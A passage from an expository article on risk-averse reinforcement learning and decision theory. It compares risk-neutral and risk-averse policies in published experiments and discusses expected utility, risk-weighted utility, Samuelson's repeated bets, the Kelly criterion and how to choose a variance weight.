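Even this result leaves some doubt about which policy has the higher mean. If each policy was tested on separate episodes, the 0.05 difference in means is only 1.5 times its standard error, while the fall in standard deviation is 2.8 times its standard error. Both policies are also far below the mean of 15.2 that a decision-maker who knew the best arm from the start would achieve. Random allocation averages 12, and both policies close less than a third of that 3.2 gap. No policy that has to learn which arm is best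 could close it completely.

Ruszczyński and Zhang conjecture that the risk-averse policy did better over four stages because their features are crude and risk aversion makes the policy less sensitive to the resulting errors, but they didn't test this. The non-informative beliefs are badly wrong, which would make such errors worse. An untried arm has an estimated mean of 1, higher than any arm's true mean, and after one typical reward of 0.5 the estimate falls to 0.75.

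Another possible explanation is that the risk-neutral policy explored too little. A risk-averse policy has a reason to spread its capital, which also reveals more about the arms, so risk aversion could have raised the mean as a side effect.

### Picking the luckiest estimate

A program that maximises the mean picks the action with the highest estimated value. The highest estimate often has the largest positive error, so the program tends to pick actions it overestimates. With equal amounts of data, actions with more variable rewards have noisier estimates and are more likely to look best by chance. A penalty on variable rewards counteracts this bias.

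Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and five others give random rewards, each with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The program knows the reward of the certain action but estimates the mean of each of the others from four sampled rewards. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and if the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the five estimates is 1.38 on average.

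The risk-neutral program picks the certain action only if all five estimates are below 1. This happens 12% of the time, so its mean reward is 0.82. A risk-averse program that subtracts half the standard deviation of the rewards from each estimate picks the certain action 66% of the time. Its mean reward is higher, at 0.93, even though its objective isn't to maximize the mean.

The table also shows what happens with more samples, and when the risky actions really are better. All values were calculated for this example.

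| True mean of the risky actions | Samples per action | Mean reward, risk-neutral | Mean reward, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 1.199 | 1.160 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 1.200 | 1.001 |

The penalty raises the mean only when the risky actions are worse than the certain one, and mainly when data are scarce. With 100 samples, the risk-neutral program is close to the best possible mean whether the risky actions are better or worse, while the penalty lowers the mean by almost 0.2 when they are better.

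In sequential problems, such errors can spread between steps. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value from the highest estimated value in the next state, so an overestimate there also raises the estimates for earlier actions. Patel and Ruszczyński counter this by using one neural network to pick the next action and another to evaluate it.

They also point out that noise in the estimates has the opposite effect in a risk measure. Suppose two sampled next states are both worth 1, but their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.94. The two-draw measure therefore lowers values because of estimation errors as well as real risk, and this can offset some of the overestimation.

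The most popular remedy, according to *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), is clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of two estimates of the same value. The paper warns that too much pessimism can also hurt performance, because researchers judge these programs by their expected return.

### Planning for a worse model

Risk aversion can also protect against errors in the model. Every coherent risk measure equals the worst-case mean over a set of probability distributions close to the assumed one. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. For the two-draw measure, the limit is 1 + ϰ. If the true distribution is in the set, the true mean is at least as high as the risk-averse value.

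Suppose a policy must choose between a certain payoff of 1 and a gamble that, according to a simulator, has a 60% chance of paying 2 and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The gamble has a mean of 1.2, so the risk-neutral policy takes it. Under the two-draw measure with ϰ = 0.5, the gamble is worth only 0.96, as if the chance of success were 48%, so the risk-averse policy takes the certain 1. If the simulator is right, risk aversion lowers the mean by 0.2. But if the true chance of success is 45%, the gamble averages 0.9 and the risk-averse policy has the higher mean.

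Patel and Ruszczyński found evidence for this effect in 2026. In their problem, an underwater robot collects information, must deliver it at transmission points, and risks destruction at every step. They tested policies in 300 environments that they hadn't used for training. Whenever the simulator was wrong, the worse-of-two-draws measure improved the mean and reduced the semideviation on the side of bad outcomes. This links the higher mean to model error much more directly than the bandit experiment does.

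*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) estimated a model of a grid problem from different numbers of samples to vary the size of the model error. When samples were few and the error was large, maximising the expected return in the estimated model could produce a policy significantly worse than the existing one. A robust method did much better by keeping the existing policy wherever the model was unreliable. This is only indirect evidence about risk aversion, because the robust method guards against uncertainty about the model and doesn't penalise variable returns.

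### Reservoirs, heating and a robot

*RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) compared risk-neutral and risk-averse planners that improve their decisions by following the gradient of simulated returns. The risk-averse planners maximized the mean return minus a multiple of its variance, which approximates exponential utility. Some planners committed to a fixed sequence of actions, while others learned a policy that reacts to the current state.

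Risk-averse planners had the higher mean in two of three problems: keeping five connected reservoirs within safe water levels, and heating five rooms without letting any get too cold. The reservoir result is unlikely to be luck, since each planner had 250,000 test runs. In the third problem, which was navigation, the risk-neutral reactive policy had the highest mean because it took the direct route through a zone where movement is unpredictable.

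Patton and colleagues say the risk-averse planners did better because they avoided the penalties for leaving the safe range. But the risk-neutral objective already includes those penalties, so this doesn't explain why the risk-neutral planners failed to avoid them.

In the heating problem, the gradient may explain the result. The penalty is a fixed amount that applies as soon as a room falls below a temperature limit, so it has no slope. If the program differentiates the reward as written, the risk-neutral planner gets no signal that more heat would make penalties rarer. The variance provides that signal, because runs with penalties are far below the mean and so get extra weight in its gradient. This would fit the observed policies, since the risk-neutral planners kept rooms near the limit and the risk-averse reactive policy kept them consistently warm. This explanation is a conjecture, and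 it can't account for the reservoir result, because that penalty grows gradually.

*Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023), which introduced mini-batch measures, studied an earlier version of the underwater robot problem, with five places to visit and two transmission points. The policy learned with the worse of two draws often outperformed the risk-neutral one. In one of the two layouts shown, it was far better on both the mean and the semideviation.

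The paper attributes this to risk aversion offsetting errors in the features, but doesn't test that explanation. Choosing each move by its estimated value one step ahead failed badly because small errors in the estimates for neighbouring positions determined the choice, which suggests that overestimation played a part. The researchers instead used a simple rule with one adjustable threshold and compared estimates further ahead.

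### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) has the most controlled comparison. In offline learning, a program learns from recorded data and can't try actions to correct its estimates. Kang and Kwon's program generates several candidate actions, predicts a distribution of returns for each, and picks the one with the highest score. The risk-averse score gives more weight to low returns. At its default setting, it is approximately the expected value of the lowest of three returns drawn from the predicted distribution.

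They then changed only the scoring rule, which affects both training and the choice of actions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a simulated robot reached its goal in three maze tasks, averaged over five training seeds.

| Scoring rule | Humanoid, large maze | Ant, maze with teleporters | Ant, large maze with exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77 | 38 | 84 |
| CVaR | 83 | 54 | 2 |
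| Exponential utility | 79 | 44 | 86 |
| Mean minus variance | 80 | 46 | 85 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 87 | 71 | 93 |

In the experiment, changing the rule raised the success rate. The mean return also depends on how quickly the robot reaches the goal, but in mazes like these the two should usually rise and fall together.

Kang and Kwon argue that their rule works because it avoids unreliable actions whose recorded returns were sometimes high by chance, but they didn't isolate this cause. Their rule did give the lowest variance in the predicted returns, but lower variance alone doesn't explain success. In the maze with exploratory data, CVaR reduced this variance by 13%, yet success fell to 2%. In the maze with teleporters, CVaR raised the variance by 8%, and success still rose from 38% to 54%.

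### Telling the explanations apart

An exact solution of the same problem shows how far each policy's mean falls short of the highest possible one. In the 2023 robot study, the researchers could still compute exact solutions for individual layouts. But an exact solution only measures the shortfall. To find its cause, researchers need to change one part of the experiment at a time:

- If the cause is noisy estimates, more training data should let the risk-neutral policy catch up and usually overtake the risk-averse one.
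- If the features are too crude, more training won't be enough, but richer features should help.
- If the model is wrong, the risk-neutral policy should have the higher mean inside the training simulator and lose its lead only outside it.
- If the risk-neutral policy explores too little, rewarding exploration directly should raise its mean without any penalty on risk.

The assignment problem with deterministic rewards is a partial check. The risk-neutral policy had the higher mean there, as it should when the features are exact and the training simulator matches the test. For the four-stage bandit, the obvious next step is to repeat the comparison with many more than 5,000 episodes, and then with a richer set of features. Longer training would also be easy to test on Patton and colleagues' planners, since each training run took less than three minutes.

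## When is a lower mean worth accepting?

Whether a narrower spread justifies a lower mean depends on what the rewards are worth to the people who receive them and on how often the decision recurs.

### The expected-utility answer

In expected-utility theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision-maker values it, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, losing $100 lowers utility by more than winning $100 raises it. A person will then accept a lower average payoff to avoid a gamble.

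To see how much lower, let the return G have mean m and variance v, and let π be the largest amount the person would give up on average to make the return certain. If u is the utility function, then

u(m − π) = E[u(G)].

When the spread is small, the left side is close to u(m) − πu′(m) and the right side is close to u(m) + ½u″(m)v. Setting these equal gives

π ≈ ½Av, with A = −u″(m)/u′(m).

This is the Arrow–Pratt approximation. A is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls. The variance weight λ is therefore half A. For exponential utility, A is the constant θ. Smith and Chapman, who work with costs, interpret the mean cost plus the variance penalty as the most a rational risk-averse person would pay to insure against the cost.

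Suppose the seller in the two-offer problem has savings of 1 and logarithmic utility, for which A is 1 divided by wealth. The second offer has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so the premium is about ½ × (1/1.5) × (1/12) = 0.028, and the seller should accept any first offer above 0.472. With savings of 10, the threshold rises to 0.496, so this seller should act almost like a risk-neutral one when the stakes are small compared with their wealth.

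Some rewards are already proportional to the decision-maker's utility, and for these expected-utility theory recommends the risk-neutral policy. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If utility is proportional to the number of cures, the theory recommends the gamble, which cures 1.01 people on average.

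In decision theory, a utility function can reflect an attitude to risk as well as the value of each outcome. Someone could value every cure equally and still have a utility function that favours a guaranteed cure over a gamble with the same expected number of cures. If a reward function already includes this attitude, adding a penalty for variance counts the same aversion twice.

### Caring about the spread itself

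On another view, a person can value every dollar equally and still reasonably care how the possible outcomes are spread. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory with three ingredients: how much a person values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. If the possible utilities are u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

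u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ. The function r describes the attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability.

Someone who values every dollar equally is offered a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. The mean is $50. With r(p) = p², the value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the person refuses.

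The two-draw measure from the assignment experiment has the same form. If one draw reaches a given level with probability p, two independent draws both reach it with probability p², so r(p) = p² gives the expected value of the worse of two draws. With mixing weight ϰ, the measure corresponds to r(p) = (1 − ϰ)p + ϰp². Ruszczyński and Zhang apply it at every stage, while Buchak's formula evaluates a whole gamble at once.

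A choice like those devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows why some people find expected utility too restrictive. One of 100 tickets is drawn at random. Option A pays nothing on ticket 1 and $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, while option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If the other 66 tickets pay $2,400 under both options, B guarantees $2,400, and many people choose it. If those 66 tickets pay nothing, many of the same people choose A. Expected utility rules out this switch because the 66 tickets add the same amount to both options. Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² allows it if the utility of $2,400 is between 85% and 94% of the utility of $3,500.

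### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but was willing to take 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets have a mean gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse a series of 100 bets if they would refuse a single one at every level of wealth the series could produce. Whatever the first 99 bets yield, adding the last one lowers expected utility, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

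The theorem doesn't show that refusing one bet is irrational. Samuelson pointed out that it also doesn't apply if the person would accept the bet after becoming richer. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, considers a choice between a certain $400 and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. With logarithmic utility, a person with almost no savings takes the $400, but prefers the coin flip once their wealth exceeds about $800. Over six rounds, flipping every time has a higher expected utility than taking the $400 every time.

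*Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". But a person can also lose more on a longer series. *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion* shows that if people's absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, a common assumption, the wealth they need before accepting N bets rises with N. Someone too poor to accept one bet is therefore also too poor to accept a hundred.

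Under risk-weighted utility, the colleague can consistently reject one bet and accept a hundred at any level of wealth. With r(p) = p² and every dollar equally valuable, one bet is worth −$25, two together are worth −$12.50, three together about $9, and a hundred together over $4,000. The value improves because the spread grows more slowly than the mean as bets are added.

These values violate a principle called event-wise dominance. Whether the first bet wins or loses, the person would rather not add a second, yet before the first coin lands they prefer two bets to one. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* shows that Samuelson's argument depends on this principle, which people who think risk aversion can be rational have reason to reject. They can still accept the weaker rule that an option is at least as good overall if it is at least as good in every fully specified outcome. That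 rule allows the second bet, because adding it is better whenever it wins.

### Choosing one step at a time

Preferences like these cause trouble when the bets arrive one by one. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and treats them as fixed. They know they will refuse the hundredth bet, so they refuse the ninety-ninth and, by the same reasoning, every earlier one. They would pay up to about $4,000 to be forced to accept the whole series. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, so they take all 100 bets without paying.

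The seller who cares about the worst half of outcomes faces the same problem. The worst half averages 0.420 under the best plan, but only 0.388 if the seller reconsiders after seeing the first offer. A seller who foresees this would therefore pay up to 0.03 to be held to the plan.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that a sophisticated chooser with risk-weighted preferences may refuse useful information even when offered a small payment to accept it. The chooser refuses because they foresee that the information would change their later choice, and they prefer to avoid that change. Yet they could have taken the payment and still made the original choice, which would have left them better off.

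Buchak replies that this better plan is never available at any single moment to someone who can't bind their future self. The situation resembles a game in which two people each act reasonably but both end up worse off. Someone who can bind their future self can choose resolutely and avoid the loss. Saying the plan is unavailable treats a person's later self much like somebody else, and choosing resolutely may require acting against the preferences one has at the time.

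In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) argues that resolute choice creates a different difficulty. People face small risks throughout their lives, such as whether to take an unreliable train to work. A resolute person who considers all these risks together will choose almost as if maximising the mean, so the theory no longer justifies the everyday caution it was meant to explain. If people may instead consider each risk separately, their choices depend on how they happen to group their decisions. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that the theory also has difficulty accounting for the Allais choices once it covers all of a person's decisions, and they reject two replies by Buchak.

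Wilkinson answers that many exceptions remain. Repetition never makes a risk-averse person indifferent between two options with equal means, and it never changes the choice of someone with exponential utility. It also has little effect on rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to start a war.

It can also take many repetitions for the option with the higher mean to become better. With logarithmic utility, Wilkinson calculates that a 1% chance of curing 101 people becomes better than the certain cure only after 5,060 repetitions. For risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives a figure of 11, but this appears to be a mistake. By that formula, 11 gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the certain option. Using the normal approximation, the figure is about 320,000, which strengthens Wilkinson's case.

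### Adding up runs of the assignment problem

The assignment policies show how quickly repetition can matter. If returns are roughly normal, the 5% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The table shows this quantile for the total return over several independent runs with deterministic rewards, using the means and standard deviations that Ruszczyński and Zhang measured.

| Runs added up | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
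|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 1.470 |
| 5 | 10.009 | 10.009 |
| 20 | 44.51 | 44.34 |
| 100 | 234.9 | 233.6 |

In a single run, the risk-averse policy has the better 5% quantile. Over n runs, its disadvantage in the mean grows in proportion to n, while its advantage in standard deviation grows only with √n. The two policies tie when

n = (1.645 / exchange rate)²,

which is 4.98 for the measured exchange rate of 0.74. For the 1% quantile, 2.326 replaces 1.645, and the tie comes at about ten runs.

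The figure of five is rough. The exact policies give about six, and the earlier range of 0.4 to 1.3 for the exchange rate gives 2 to 17. With Bernoulli rewards, the measured exchange rate of 2.2 is above 1.645, so the risk-neutral policy has the better 5% quantile even in one run. However, that measured rate is very imprecise.

The risk-neutral policy can overtake at the 5% quantile without being likely to finish far ahead. If the two policies face separate jobs, the risk-neutral total is higher only about 52% of the time after five runs, and it would take about 6,800 runs for that chance to reach 95%.

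For someone who maximises the mean minus λ times the variance of the total outcome, the same policy is best for one independent run or a thousand, because the total's mean and variance both grow in proportion to the number of runs.

Samuelson argued that insurers, by contrast, reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more people, and that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. If n people each receive 1/n of the total from n independent runs, each person's share has the same mean as a single run but 1/n of the variance. Lippman and Mamer likewise show that a risk-averse investor will join a large enough syndicate to make investments they would refuse alone.

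### When repetition doesn't help

The law of large numbers doesn't help if one bad outcome ends the series. Suppose a reusable spacecraft earns 10 per successful mission, but each mission has a 5% chance of destroying it and earning nothing. A gentler policy earns 8 per successful mission and has a 1% chance of destruction. The mean earnings from one mission are 9.5 and 7.9, but if the spacecraft flies until it is destroyed, the expected totals are 190 and 792. A risk-neutral planner should therefore choose the gentler policy if the objective covers the spacecraft's whole life.

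Repetition also helps less when outcomes are positively correlated, for instance because a recession affects every run. If any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the total over n runs is n[1 + (n − 1)ρ] times the variance of one run. With a correlation of 0.1 under both assignment policies, they tie at the 5% quantile after nine runs instead of five. With a correlation above about 0.2, the risk-neutral policy never overtakes the risk-averse one at that quantile.

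However, correlation between runs matters only if it is in the part of the risk that the policies change. If the same eight workers served in every run, the returns would be strongly correlated, but the exact risk-neutral policy would still overtake the risk-averse one by the fourth run, because risk aversion barely changes the variance that comes from the workers' weights.

When rewards multiply, maximising the mean can make losing nearly everything almost certain. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability 0.6 and stakes the same fraction f of their wealth each time. The mean is highest when f = 1, but one loss then takes everything. The Kelly criterion instead maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which gives f = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. After 100 bets, a gambler who stakes 20% typically has 7.5 times their starting wealth. Staking 50% gives a far higher mean, but typically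 leaves the gambler with about 3% of their starting wealth.

For small bets, the average logarithm of wealth grows by roughly the mean percentage gain minus half its variance, so the Kelly criterion resembles a mean–variance objective with λ = ½. The Kelly criterion is the best rule for people with logarithmic utility, and more risk-averse people would stake less.

Finally, a predictable total doesn't help people who each bear a single outcome. A hospital that treats thousands of patients can predict its average result closely, but each patient still faces the full spread. If the return from each assignment run goes to a different person, the relevant comparison is between policies over a single run, unless the recipients can pool their returns.

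### Choosing λ

A decision-maker can set the highest chance of loss they will tolerate, test policies trained with several values of λ on new runs, and choose the one with the highest mean among those within the limit. In Abdin's satellite missions, an operator who tolerates an 11% chance of a net loss would choose the policy with λ = 0.1, while one who tolerates only 8% would choose λ = 0.3. This method doesn't require a utility function, but it doesn't account for the size of the losses.

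Another approach is to ask what guaranteed amount the decision-maker would accept in place of a coin flip. If the flip gives h above or below its mean, its variance is h², so accepting π less than the mean implies λ ≈ π/h². Someone who would exchange a coin flip between 2 and 3 for a guaranteed 2.4 has λ = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The stakes of the flip should be about as large as the real ones, because λ can change with wealth.

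A rough estimate of λ may be enough to choose between two policies. They are equally good when λ is at its break-even value, the mean lost divided by the variance removed. This is 0.0168/0.0272, or about 0.62, for the learned assignment policies with deterministic rewards, and about 0.56 for the exact policies. The person with λ = 0.4 should therefore choose the risk-neutral policy. Someone with logarithmic utility should too, even if the return were their entire wealth, because their λ would be only about 0.2.

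In the satellite missions, the break-even value of λ is 0.08 between the policies trained with λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, and 0.14 between those trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. To choose among the three policies, an operator needs to know λ precisely only if it is close to 0.08 or 0.14.

If the decision-maker cares about a low quantile of the total return, the appropriate λ depends on the number of runs. For normally distributed returns, comparing the two assignment policies by their 5% quantile over a single run is equivalent to using a λ of 1.38, which is 1.645 divided by the sum of their standard deviations. Over n independent runs, the equivalent λ is smaller by a factor of √n, which makes it 0.62 for five runs and 0.31 for twenty. A λ chosen to protect the 5% quantile of one run is therefore more than four times too large for protecting the 5% quantile of the total over twenty runs.
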